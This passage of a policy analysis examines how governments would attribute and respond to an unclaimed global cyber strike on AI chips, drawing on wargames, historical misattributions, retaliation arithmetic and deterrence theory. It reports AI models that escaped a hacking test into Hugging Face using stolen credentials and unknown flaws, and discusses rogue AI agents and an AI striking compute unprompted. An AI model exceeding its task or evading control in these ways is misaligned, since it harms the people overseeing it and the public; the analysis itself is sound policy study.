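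### What outsiders do not know

Comparisons of open and closed models usually start from the date of release, but developers have their models for months before that. During that time, only the developer, and perhaps its government, knows what the model can do.

On 5 December 2026, for example, the two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers had found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

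If an attack in November had depended on breaking that kind of cryptography, a Chinese investigator would have had no public evidence that either company could do it, and would probably have suspected the US National Security Agency. After 5 December, the suspects would include both companies and a government that both had informed. Anyone who had assumed that only one developer was so advanced would have been wrong, because two had made such discoveries at about the same time.

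Others may have the same capability. The statement includes the remark that "American labs are not the only research labs". The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed, so an intelligence agency could have found them years ago and kept quiet. Such secrecy has a precedent. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, devised essentially the same encryption method that three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published four years later as RSA. GCHQ did not reveal this until 1997.

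AI also makes it harder to infer who carried out an attack from the expertise it required. Earlier in 2026 Mythos Preview found an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that human experts had been reviewing for more than two years. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher in charge mostly managed the project and was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. If this had been a crime, an investigator who considered only the few specialists in the field would have missed the person responsible.

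Secrecy should make analysts put more weight on suspects they have not thought of. In the table, a 5% chance of an unlisted but equally capable attacker lowers the probability that the developer was responsible from 69% to 52%. With several developers testing models that nobody outside has seen, 5% looks low. But some governments would know more than others. The US government knew about the cryptographic weaknesses before the public did, and might have a fairly good idea of what American developers could do. Beijing would know more about Chinese developers. The two governments would therefore have different lists of suspects, and neither could easily show the other its reasons.

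### Having an ability and using it

Even if investigators somehow established that the strike needed one particular model that only one developer had built, they would still need to find out who had used it. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Four weeks later North Korean hackers used one of them, EternalBlue, to spread WannaCry around the world. An investigator who considered only who could build EternalBlue would have blamed the United States, which later attributed the attack to North Korea.

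An AI model can also be stolen, because its abilities are in its weights, the numbers that training produces. Delaney considers it possible that a country behind in AI could keep stealing unsecured weights until quite late in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, which limits the suspects to states and large companies. If a developer could show that someone had copied its weights a month before the strike, the states would become much more likely suspects. But a lack of such evidence would not prove that the weights had never been stolen.

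"The developer did it" can also mean several things. The company's leaders might have ordered the strike, a few employees might have acted in secret, or the host state might have taken over the company and given the order. The model might also have acted without instructions. The evidence about capability would be much the same in each case, because each involves the same model. A posterior of 69% for the developer is therefore the combined probability of all the cases where its own people or its own model acted, and the probability that its chief executive gave the order is lower. A government deciding whether to arrest the company's leaders or bomb another country needs to know which case is true.

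### Whose hardware survived

Investigators would also want to know whose data centres still worked. A state seeking an advantage in AI would presumably spare its own, so if one country's were undamaged, many people would take that as proof of its guilt.

However, machines can survive for ordinary reasons. New chips take months to go into service, and a cyber attack would probably miss those still in boxes. It might also miss chips of an uncommon design and data centres disconnected for maintenance. Some leading developers rent their chips, so a surviving data centre might cast suspicion on its owner when the attacker was a tenant, or on a tenant that had nothing to do with the attack.

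An attacker might also spare a rival's machines to frame the rival, which makes their survival weaker evidence of the rival's guilt. Suppose, for illustration, that a guilty state would spare its own hardware in 60% of cases, and that an innocent state's hardware would survive by luck in 10%. Survival is then six times as probable for a guilty state as for an innocent one. If there is also a 20% chance that the real attacker would deliberately spare an innocent state's hardware, the chance that this hardware survives rises from 10% to 28%. Survival is then only about twice as probable for a guilty state as for an innocent one.

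Losing hardware does not clear a suspect either. An attacker who wanted to stop all dangerous AI would have no reason to spare its own machines. Another attacker might have meant to spare its machines but lost control of the weapon.

The Nord Stream sabotage raised the same question on a smaller scale. The only pipe that survived was part of Nord Stream 2, and in October 2022 Vladimir Putin offered to send gas to Europe through it. Some commentators thought this suggested Russia had spared the pipe on purpose, though a faulty bomb or a diver's mistake would also have left it intact. German prosecutors are not accusing Russia.

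### Who gains

Motive is most useful for identifying an attacker when few actors have one. It helped with Stuxnet because not many governments were prepared to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme. It helped less with Nord Stream because several suspects had plausible motives. Prosecutors say the saboteurs wanted to stop Russia from earning money to pay for its war, a motive that Ukraine had and its allies arguably shared. The United States had opposed the pipelines for years and also sold gas to Europe. Those who suspected Russia argued that it wanted to frighten Europe before the winter, or to escape penalties for the gas it had stopped delivering.

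A strike on AI compute would produce an even longer list. Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that it would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. Together, these give about a 42% chance of such an attack, which would support a high prior that China was responsible if only American data centres were hit. The estimate applies less well to a global strike, which would also destroy China's own AI compute and with it China's chance of catching up. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage AI, since it cannot otherwise compete. The same is true of most countries, but nearly all of them lack the means.

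Some of those who gained from the strike would be innocent. Nvidia would receive enormous orders for replacement chips, but that would not implicate the company. The attacker might also fail to gain if it misjudged what would happen after the strike. A state that expected to overtake the United States might be further behind two years later because American companies had first claim on new chips.

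Looking for whoever profited could also lead investigators away from an AI developer that acted out of fear of AI. Such a developer would lose its products and most of its income. It would want a world in which nobody builds a lethal AI, a benefit that would be shared by everyone and wouldn't be financial. Investigators would have to look instead at what developers' leaders had written and said about the dangers of AI. That would not narrow the search much, because the heads of several leading developers have warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction.

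## Who is suspected while no one has claimed the strike

Governments would have to act on a guess well before investigators had finished. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which RAND, an American research organisation, put officials and analysts in a similar position.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months starting in spring 2025. Each time, different players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns.

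In the first turn, players learned that a massive cyber attack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there were reports of similar attacks worldwide. RAND did not tell the players who had carried out the attack. In all four runs, they discussed who was most likely responsible, because their choice of response depended on it.

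If China was behind the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If the culprit was a rogue AI, one that no human controlled, players wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the AI spread. Players saw that these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation.

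Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. After a strike on AI compute, however, governments that isolated data centres would be disconnecting some of the few AI data centres that still worked, and observers abroad might find it hard to tell these from the ones the attacker had disabled.

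In every run, players wanted to know what further attacks might come, and said that uncertainty about this would push them towards stronger responses and towards preventive measures, even disruptive ones. They also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the confusion, and asked for ways to deter this. A global strike would leave little AI compute to attack again, but ministers could not rule out attacks on power grids or banks.

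The second turn was set a week later. Players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals. In all four runs, players now said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital, and that a back channel to Beijing would have been useful. A committee that had spent the week preparing to confront China would have found it hard to ask for one.

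About 50 people took part, and only 17 of them were current or former government officials. Eleven of the 12 players in the third run were analysts, while all 11 in the fourth had government experience. Smith and colleagues describe the discussions but don't count how many players suspected whom, so we can't tell whether officials were quicker than analysts to blame China. RAND has since run a larger series, with 119 participants over ten runs, but it concerned the accidental release of an AI-designed virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2026).

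The design also limits what we can learn from the exercise about a strike on AI compute. Everyone played an American official, so nobody had to decide what Beijing would think. Nobody in the story claimed the attack, truthfully or falsely. The attack killed people in a major city, whereas a strike on AI compute might kill few people directly and cause less anger, despite costing far more. RAND chose the culprit in advance, so the exercise is not evidence that a rogue AI is likely.

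### Other exercises

Most exercises of this kind tell players who the attacker is. The U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) lists this as one of the choices that made its game less realistic. Exercise designers writing in The Cipher Brief say that trying to work out who attacked is one of the easiest ways for players to get distracted, and they prefer to keep players focused on the response.

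RAND's exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France followed this pattern. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials in each country faced a wave of cyber attacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the officials' own government had backed. Attribution was not among the issues that dominated the discussions, but two findings bear on it. Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis at all. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of what its model could do, and after an unclaimed strike that developer might be a suspect.

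In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran an exercise for members of two committees of the House of Representatives. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that the lawmakers were told intelligence analysts suspected Chinese hackers of attacking American ports, railways and airports. They did not know whether China wanted to coerce Taiwan, blockade it or invade. Because the lawmakers were given a suspect, the exercise reveals little about how they would choose between several, though people who have rehearsed a Chinese attack may well think of China first when a real attack comes.

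*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri), from an earlier CSIS project, bears more directly on attribution. It describes three games from 2025 in which experts played US cabinet members after a major cyber attack. In one, a blackout hit American cities in winter just as Russia resumed its war in Ukraine. One security company blamed the Russian government, another blamed activist hackers, and the National Security Agency had reached no conclusion. Some players wanted to wait, but one said, "We should be willing to jump the gun." At the end, six of the ten players said the United States was at war with Russia.

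In another of the games, hackers poisoned Chicago's water supply while China was blockading Taiwan. American intelligence had only low confidence that the hackers were based in China, but Harding and colleagues found that events around Taiwan seemed to reduce players' doubts. Nine of the 11 said the United States was at war. They were partly reacting to the blockade itself, and the games differed in too many ways for a clean comparison. Even so, the results suggest that suspicion after a strike would depend heavily on what else was happening that week. If Chinese warships were exercising near Taiwan, many people in Washington would feel sure that China was responsible.

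### Why suspicion would fall on great powers

Almost anyone would list the United States and China among those able to disable the world's AI compute. They are also the two main rivals in AI, and each already believes the other is preparing to sabotage it. American officials say that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, has spent years gaining access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems so it can disrupt them in a conflict. China has accused an American company of something much closer to a strike on AI compute.

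On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. A back door is a hidden way into a device. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking and remotely disabling its chips. The American government had lifted a ban on selling the H20 to China about two weeks before the summons.

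The accusation drew on real American proposals. The Chip Security Act, a bill then before Congress, proposed requiring location verification for exported chips to catch smugglers. The White House had just recommended exploring the same idea. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might be able to control some chips remotely.

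Nvidia denied the charge in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that a built-in kill switch, which would let someone turn a chip off remotely, would be a gift to hackers. It also acknowledged that some American policymakers wanted one. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), was sceptical of the charge because the regulator's announcement gave so little detail.

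The dispute was continuing in November 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia staff had privately told him they could build the tracking features, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's industry association had called such features "potentially infeasible". Finding a chip is quite different from disabling it, but a Chinese official whose data centres had just stopped working might give that difference little weight.

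### The same failure seen from three capitals

Suppose AI chips fail across the world one morning, nobody claims responsibility, and neither the American nor the Chinese government was involved.

Officials in Washington would have reasons to suspect China. The attack would have fallen mainly on the United States, where most AI compute is, and they would already have heard many warnings about China. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 study of American data centres that had reportedly circulated inside the White House. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that people working for Beijing had covertly tried to manipulate the American debate about AI. Officials could explain China's own losses by reasoning that China, which has less AI compute, had accepted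 them in order to inflict much larger losses on the United States.

Beijing would see that most of the machines that failed depended on American technology, which Washington had spent years trying to keep from China. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had just issued interim rules to stop "foreign actors" from using advanced computing based on American technology. The same month, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, renewed a debate about whether the United States was doing enough to keep advanced chips from China, according to *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (PBS News, 2026). Chinese officials could see a remote shutdown as the next step. They would find it hard to explain why America had lost much more than China, but they might suppose that Washington expected to rebuild first,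 or that an American weapon had got out of control.

The same evidence could strengthen American and Chinese accusations against each other. If Nvidia's chips failed while those of the Chinese company Huawei kept working, Beijing would see proof of a kill switch in American hardware, and Washington would conclude that China had spared its own chips.

Each government would also believe it was innocent but be unable to prove this to the other. If Washington thinks there are only two serious suspects and rules itself out, only China is left. Beijing could use the same reasoning to conclude that the United States was responsible. Each would then see the other's accusation as a guilty party's attempt to shift the blame.

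Washington and Beijing would also treat AI developers differently. The US government could question the leaders of American developers within hours and might come to regard one of them as a separate suspect. Beijing would find it harder to tell an American company from the American state, especially since Anthropic and OpenAI told Washington about the weaknesses they had found in cryptography before telling anyone else.

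A European government would know it was innocent too, but that would not help it choose between Washington and Beijing. It would also have little evidence of its own. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) argues that the European Union depends too heavily on the most advanced American AI models. Many of the machines that ran those models would be in the United States, where European investigators could examine them only with American permission. European governments would feel pressure to support an ally, but many of their citizens remember the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Malaysia, which hosts large American data centres and trades heavily with China, would have even more reason to avoid taking sides. Such countries would probably be the first to call for an international investigation.

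### Early suspicions that proved wrong or unsupported

On 15 February 1898 the American battleship Maine exploded in the harbour of Havana, killing more than 260 people. Cuba was then a Spanish colony in revolt, and popular American newspapers soon blamed Spain. In March a US naval inquiry concluded that a mine had set off the ship's ammunition, but could not determine who had placed it. By the end of April the United States and Spain were at war.

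Spain had been trying to keep the United States out of Cuba and had little to gain from sinking an American ship. In 1976 a team led by the American admiral Hyman Rickover re-examined the evidence and found that the explosion had most likely begun inside the ship, probably because of a fire in a coal bunker. That would mean nobody attacked the ship, though some later researchers have disagreed with the finding.

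American officials made a similar mistake in 1998, with a better outcome, when teenagers broke into military networks in an attack that investigators named Solar Sunrise. The officials suspected Iraq, partly because the intrusions seemed timed to disrupt the American build-up in the Gulf and partly because some of the connections passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen. The FBI identified the teenagers within weeks.

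On 15 November 2022, during a Russian bombardment of Ukraine, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early news reports blamed Russia, which would have meant that Russian fire had killed people on NATO territory. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders thought the missile was probably a stray from Ukrainian air defences. Radar data and wreckage helped them correct the error quickly, but a cyber attack leaves no evidence that is as easy to interpret.

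These cases do not show how often early suspicion is wrong, since people remember the mistakes more than the correct guesses. Ukraine, for example, blamed Russia for NotPetya after four days, and its allies later agreed. But in each of the three mistaken cases, people suspected a country that their own was already confronting. After a global strike, the same habit would lead Americans to suspect China and Chinese people to suspect the United States.

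### An accident, or an AI acting alone

Many engineers would at first suspect a fault rather than an attack. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers around the world in a few hours. If only Nvidia's chips failed, a bad software update would be a reasonable first guess. That explanation would be much harder to believe if chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Huawei all failed on the same day, because they run different software.

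People can also mistake sabotage for an accident. Iranian engineers reportedly blamed faulty parts and their own colleagues for the damage that Stuxnet was doing to their centrifuges. After a global strike, some of those involved would have reasons to prefer one explanation. A government that feared war might prefer to call the damage an accident while it investigated. A chipmaker facing lawsuits over defective products would prefer to blame an attack. Insurers might too, if they could then treat it as an act of war and refuse to pay. Insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck on that ground after the NotPetya cyberattack, but Merck won in the New Jersey courts.

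Officials would take the possibility of a rogue AI more seriously now than when RAND ran its exercise. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. CSIS reports that the models got onto the internet, then combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to complete the task they were given. An AI that disabled the world's AI compute while pursuing a narrow goal would be a far more extreme case of the same kind of behaviour.

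An AI needs hardware to run, which is a good reason to doubt that one would deliberately destroy that hardware to gain power. This reason is weaker if the AI misjudged the effects of its actions or didn't care about its own survival. The theory that an AI was responsible would also be hard to test. In RAND's second turn, the agents were still active and taking over factories, so people could watch what they did. After a global strike, the AI responsible might no longer be running anywhere.

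Some governments might suspect that another government had carried out the strike to stop a rogue AI. RAND's players considered similar measures once they knew that AI agents were behind the attack in their game. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. A government that believed the strike was meant to stop a rogue AI would have less reason to retaliate, but it would urgently want to know whether the AI was gone.

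## How governments decide whether to retaliate when they are unsure

A government that suspects another country of a strike has to decide whether its suspicion is strong enough to act on. It may never respond if it insists on certainty, but it may attack a country that did nothing if it acts too early.

### The confidence that retaliation requires

Suppose a government gains B if it punishes the true attacker and loses C if it punishes an innocent party. B covers whatever retaliation achieves, such as discouraging further attacks or satisfying an angry public. C covers the damage from a conflict started by mistake. If p is the probability that the suspect is guilty, the expected value of retaliating is

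pB − (1 − p)C

Doing nothing is worth zero, so retaliation pays when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Rearranging this gives a threshold:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a mistaken response would do four times as much harm as a correct one would do good (C = 4B), the government needs to be more than 80% confident before it retaliates. If the harm and the good are equal (C = B), anything over 50% is enough. In the worked example about the attacker's capability, the evidence gave a 69% probability that an AI developer was responsible. Two governments with that evidence could reasonably reach different decisions about whether to retaliate.

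The threshold can be much higher when the suspect has nuclear weapons. If the harm to the United States from wrongly attacking China were 99 times the benefit of a justified attack, Washington would need 99% confidence. Even a justified attack might do more harm than good, because China could hit back. In that case, no amount of evidence would make retaliation worthwhile.

Fear of a second attack lowers the threshold for retaliation. Suppose punishing the true attacker would also prevent a second attack that would do the victim an average of D in harm. The benefit of a correct response rises from B to B + D, so the threshold falls to C ÷ (B + D + C). The table shows the effect if D is three times B.

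| Cost of a mistake | No second attack feared | Second attack feared |
|---|---|---|
| C = 4B | 80% | 50% |
| C = B | 50% | 20% |

A government that retaliates once it is 20% sure of a suspect's guilt would attack a suspect up to four times as likely to be innocent as guilty. It could even have reason to attack two or three suspects at once. The fear can have this effect even when it is unfounded, and it pushed players in RAND's exercise towards stronger responses.

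The formula leaves out the option of waiting. If further investigation would settle who was responsible, waiting would let a government retaliate only against a guilty party and avoid an expected loss of (1 − p)C. With a probability of 69% and C = B, the avoided loss is 0.31B. So even a government confident enough to retaliate under the formula should wait, unless it would lose about a third of the value of a correct response by delaying. Fear of a second attack also affects this choice by making delay look more harmful.

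This arithmetic helps explain how two ministers could accept the same intelligence report and still disagree about what to do. In practice, ministers would not do the calculation, and nobody could give them reliable values for B and C.

### Suspects who hide behind one another

So far the probability of guilt has come only from the evidence. But potential attackers also consider whom the victim is likely to blame when they decide whether to attack. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem mathematically.

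The model has one defender and any number of potential attackers. In the first stage, one of the attackers may get a chance to attack, which it can take or pass up. In the second, the defender receives a signal, which stands for all its evidence about whether an attack took place and who carried it out. The defender then decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone. Because the signal can be misleading, the defender may miss a real attack, see an attack that never happened or blame the wrong party.

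An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if it suffers retaliation. The defender gains y by retaliating against a guilty party. Retaliating against an innocent party gives the defender y − 1, a loss because y is less than 1. The defender therefore retaliates when it thinks the probability that a suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − y. This is the threshold derived above, with B = y and C = 1 − y.

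A potential attacker also has a threshold, attacking only if x, its benefit from the attack as a fraction of the harm retaliation would do to it, is greater than the increase in its risk of retaliation. For example, if an attack would raise that risk from 10% to 50%, it attacks only if x is above 0.4. A country that expects to be blamed whether or not it attacks therefore has less to lose by attacking.

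The main result is that suspicion of one country affects the behaviour of all the others. If Russia becomes more aggressive, the defender will be quicker to blame Russia for any attack and slower to blame North Korea. North Korea then runs less risk, so it attacks more often. Wolitzky told MIT News that a habit of retaliating against Russia and China would give North Korea and Iran "impunity".

The same could happen with AI developers. If governments came to see them as likely culprits, perhaps because some of their staff had discussed pivotal acts, a state that wanted to sabotage AI could hide more easily and would be bolder as a result. A developer might also be impossible to deter. In the model, an attacker whose x is above 1 always attacks, because the harm it suffers from retaliation can never exceed 1. Someone convinced that advanced AI was about to kill everyone would be in that position.

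Better evidence can weaken deterrence. In an example from Baliga and colleagues, the United States sometimes detects what looks like an attack from North Korean servers. It detects this signal after three quarters of real attacks, but also a quarter of the time when there has been no attack. With the example's parameter values, North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses and that they can find in a quarter of its attacks. Finding the code makes them certain that North Korea attacked, but when they don't find it, they have more reason than before to suspect a false alarm, so the United States becomes less likely to retaliate in those cases. As a result, North Korea attacks more often, at a third of its opportunities.

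In the model, giving the defender a more destructive way to retaliate always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder option can weaken it, because the defender will be tempted to use that option whenever the evidence is ambiguous. Once a strike has happened, though, the government has already failed to deter it, and a milder response, such as sanctions, would limit the harm if the government blamed the wrong culprit.

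Baliga and colleagues also conclude that a defender that can commit to a policy in advance should threaten more retaliation overall, which makes every attacker more cautious, but may do better to retaliate less after some ambiguous signals. They had already recommended such a policy in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), which calls for aggressive retaliation when an attack's origin is clear and restraint when it isn't.

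A global strike would differ from the model in having many victims, each with its own evidence and threshold for retaliating. Even if most of them held back, the least patient could start a conflict that the others had decided to avoid. If five governments each had an independent 10% chance of retaliating against the wrong party, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 41%.

### Public and military support for retaliation

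Survey experiments, in which researchers give each group of people a different version of an imaginary attack and compare their answers, provide some evidence about how people react to uncertain attribution. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) varied whether the attack was cyber or physical, how much damage it did, and how certain and how fast the attribution was. Public support for retaliation was high regardless of the scale of the damage. Covertness, meaning uncertain or slow attribution, reduced support the most. Support was also lower for physical attacks that were equally covert.

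In 2019 Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider reported that the public was less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. Hedgecock and Sukin note that the reason was unclear. People may have been more lenient because they assume that cyber attacks are hard to trace. If so, they might not be lenient about a cyber strike on AI compute once somebody had convincingly identified the attacker.

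Deaths also seem to affect support for retaliation. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) found support for retaliating against cyber attacks that caused casualties. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that Americans were sceptical of retaliating for SolarWinds, which was espionage and killed nobody. A strike on AI compute would fall between these cases because it would be very costly but not very deadly.

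Support for retaliation also depends on who the suspect is. The study *Cyberattacks and public opinion* asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of scenarios, which also varied the form of retaliation and the risk of escalation. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China was responsible for an attack in one scenario, and 40% certain that the United Kingdom was responsible in the other. Support fell as certainty fell, but respondents gave rivals the benefit of the doubt less often than they gave it to allies. Hostility towards a country can therefore make people think it is more likely to be guilty and also demand less proof.

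The most detailed results come from *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026), a survey of 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet read about an attack on American forces in Somalia that caused 12 casualties, four of them American soldiers. The attack was either armed or cyber, and the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. Each cadet then chose one of eight responses, which ranged from doing nothing to physically attacking a state.

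Sukin and Hedgecock studied deniability, which they distinguish from uncertainty. A government may be almost sure that Iran directed an attack, but if insurgents carried it out, Iran can still deny responsibility. They counted a response as escalation if it used physical force after a cyber attack, or targeted the insurgents' sponsor after an attack by insurgents. By this measure, 40.7% of cadets escalated after a cyber attack and only 5.0% after an armed attack.

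Part of that gap comes from the design of the experiment, because cadets who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army had no way to escalate further. Sukin and Hedgecock therefore compared the answers with the rates expected by chance. After a cyber attack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54% of cadets escalated, against an expected 43%. After an armed attack by the same insurgents, 9% escalated, against an expected 29%. The effect remains, but it is smaller than in the headline figures.

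Deniability also made the responses milder. When the Iranian army was the attacker, 27% of cadets wanted a physical attack on Iran. When the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran, only 7% did, although 71% of the cadets in that group thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong. Most preferred to punish the insurgents. One cadet explained that the United States could not necessarily prove the Iranian connection and would look "in the wrong" if it attacked Iran.

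These results do not necessarily contradict the 2023 study, in which covertness reduced support for retaliation, because the two studies measured different things. The earlier study measured the public's support for retaliating, while the later one measured whether cadets' preferred response went further than the attack. Someone who answers a small cyber attack with a small raid has escalated, even though the response is limited.

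Governments have so far been more cautious than the third of cadets who answered a cyber attack with physical force. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) reports the optimists' argument that no cyber attack had yet provoked an armed response. There is at least one apparent exception. In 2019, as Baliga and colleagues note, Israel bombed a building that allegedly housed Hamas hackers. Israel was already fighting Hamas and had little doubt about whom it was hitting. Neither the surveys nor the record includes a cyber attack nearly as damaging as a global strike would be, so past restraint is weak evidence that governments would hold back after such a strike.

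### Secrecy that both sides keep

Rivals often help keep each other's covert actions secret to avoid escalation, as Poznansky and Perkoski noted. This is the central argument of *Secret Wars* (2018) by the political scientist Austin Carson. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew combat missions against American aircraft. American intelligence agencies knew, but the US government kept quiet because publicity would have led to demands for a wider war.

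Carson argues that leaders who stay silent in this way avoid pressure from hawks at home and also signal to the adversary that both sides want to keep the conflict limited. The silence can work even when many outsiders know the truth, as long as neither government officially confirms it.

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. American and Israeli intelligence had concluded that it was a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help, and the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged that it was very likely a reactor. Israel said nothing about the attack, and its military censors kept the story out of the Israeli press. Israeli officials thought Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would be less likely to retaliate if Israel did not humiliate him in public.

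Assad took the chance to avoid retaliating. Syria announced that Israeli planes had entered its airspace and dropped munitions without doing any damage, and Assad later said they had hit an unused military building. Syria demolished what was left and built something else on the site. When the United States published its evidence in April 2008, American officials said they had waited because they feared publicity would push Syria to retaliate. Syria never retaliated, and Israel did not publicly acknowledge the strike for more than a decade, until March 2018.

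Syria had little doubt that Israel had bombed its reactor, but the secrecy still worked because both governments wanted silence. Assad could not complain about losing the reactor without admitting that he had been building it in secret. The site was also remote, and ordinary Syrians lost nothing they would have noticed.

A global strike would meet almost none of these conditions. Users would notice it at once, listed companies would have to tell shareholders about their losses, and most owners would have no secret of their own to protect. Even if the United States and China both decided to call the strike an accident, a single European government or security company could publish evidence that it was an attack.

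Even if governments could not hide the damage, they could still keep quiet about who was responsible. An attack on Saudi Arabia's oil industry suggests that this might be enough to help them avoid retaliating. On 14 September 2019, drones and missiles hit two facilities and temporarily halted about half of the country's oil production. The Houthis, a Yemeni group aligned with Iran, claimed responsibility. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied involvement despite contrary video evidence. Neither country openly attacked Iran in return. The damage was visible around the world and few people believed Iran's denial, but the denial made restraint easier to defend.

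That case is only partly reassuring. Saudi Arabia restored its oil production within weeks, whereas replacing the world's AI chips would take far longer, and anger could grow as the shortage continued. Saudi Arabia was also the only country attacked, so it could settle its response with Washington. Carson's argument probably still holds in a weaker form. A government that privately concluded that a nuclear power was responsible might say for months that the evidence was inconclusive, and use the time to negotiate. It could not keep saying so if a rival party or an ally published the evidence.

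### The MAIM ladder

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a form of deterrence that relies on some sabotage being mild enough for governments to tolerate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, so a state that tried should expect others to sabotage its project, and this expectation should deter it. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself.

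They set out an example of an escalation ladder, from the mildest actions to the most severe:

1. Spying on AI developers.
2. Covert sabotage, such as secretly degrading the training of a model.
3. Overt cyber attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Broader hostilities, which include large attacks on many data centres and threats against things unrelated to AI.

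Hendrycks and colleagues want rival powers to discuss such a ladder in advance, so that no one mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also want states to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. A global strike would hit both and go straight to the top of the ladder.

Some writers claim that covert sabotage could, in some cases, severely disrupt a project "with minimal diplomatic fallout". This is plausible for a single project. Training a large model is unpredictable, so its developers might not recognise sabotage, just as Iranian engineers at first missed Stuxnet. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that someone sabotaged them and, if so, an 80% chance that it was China. That makes the chance that China sabotaged them only 24%, well below what most governments would need before retaliating. But this protects the attacker only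 while the victim doubts that there was an attack, and if differently designed chips failed worldwide, that doubt would soon disappear.

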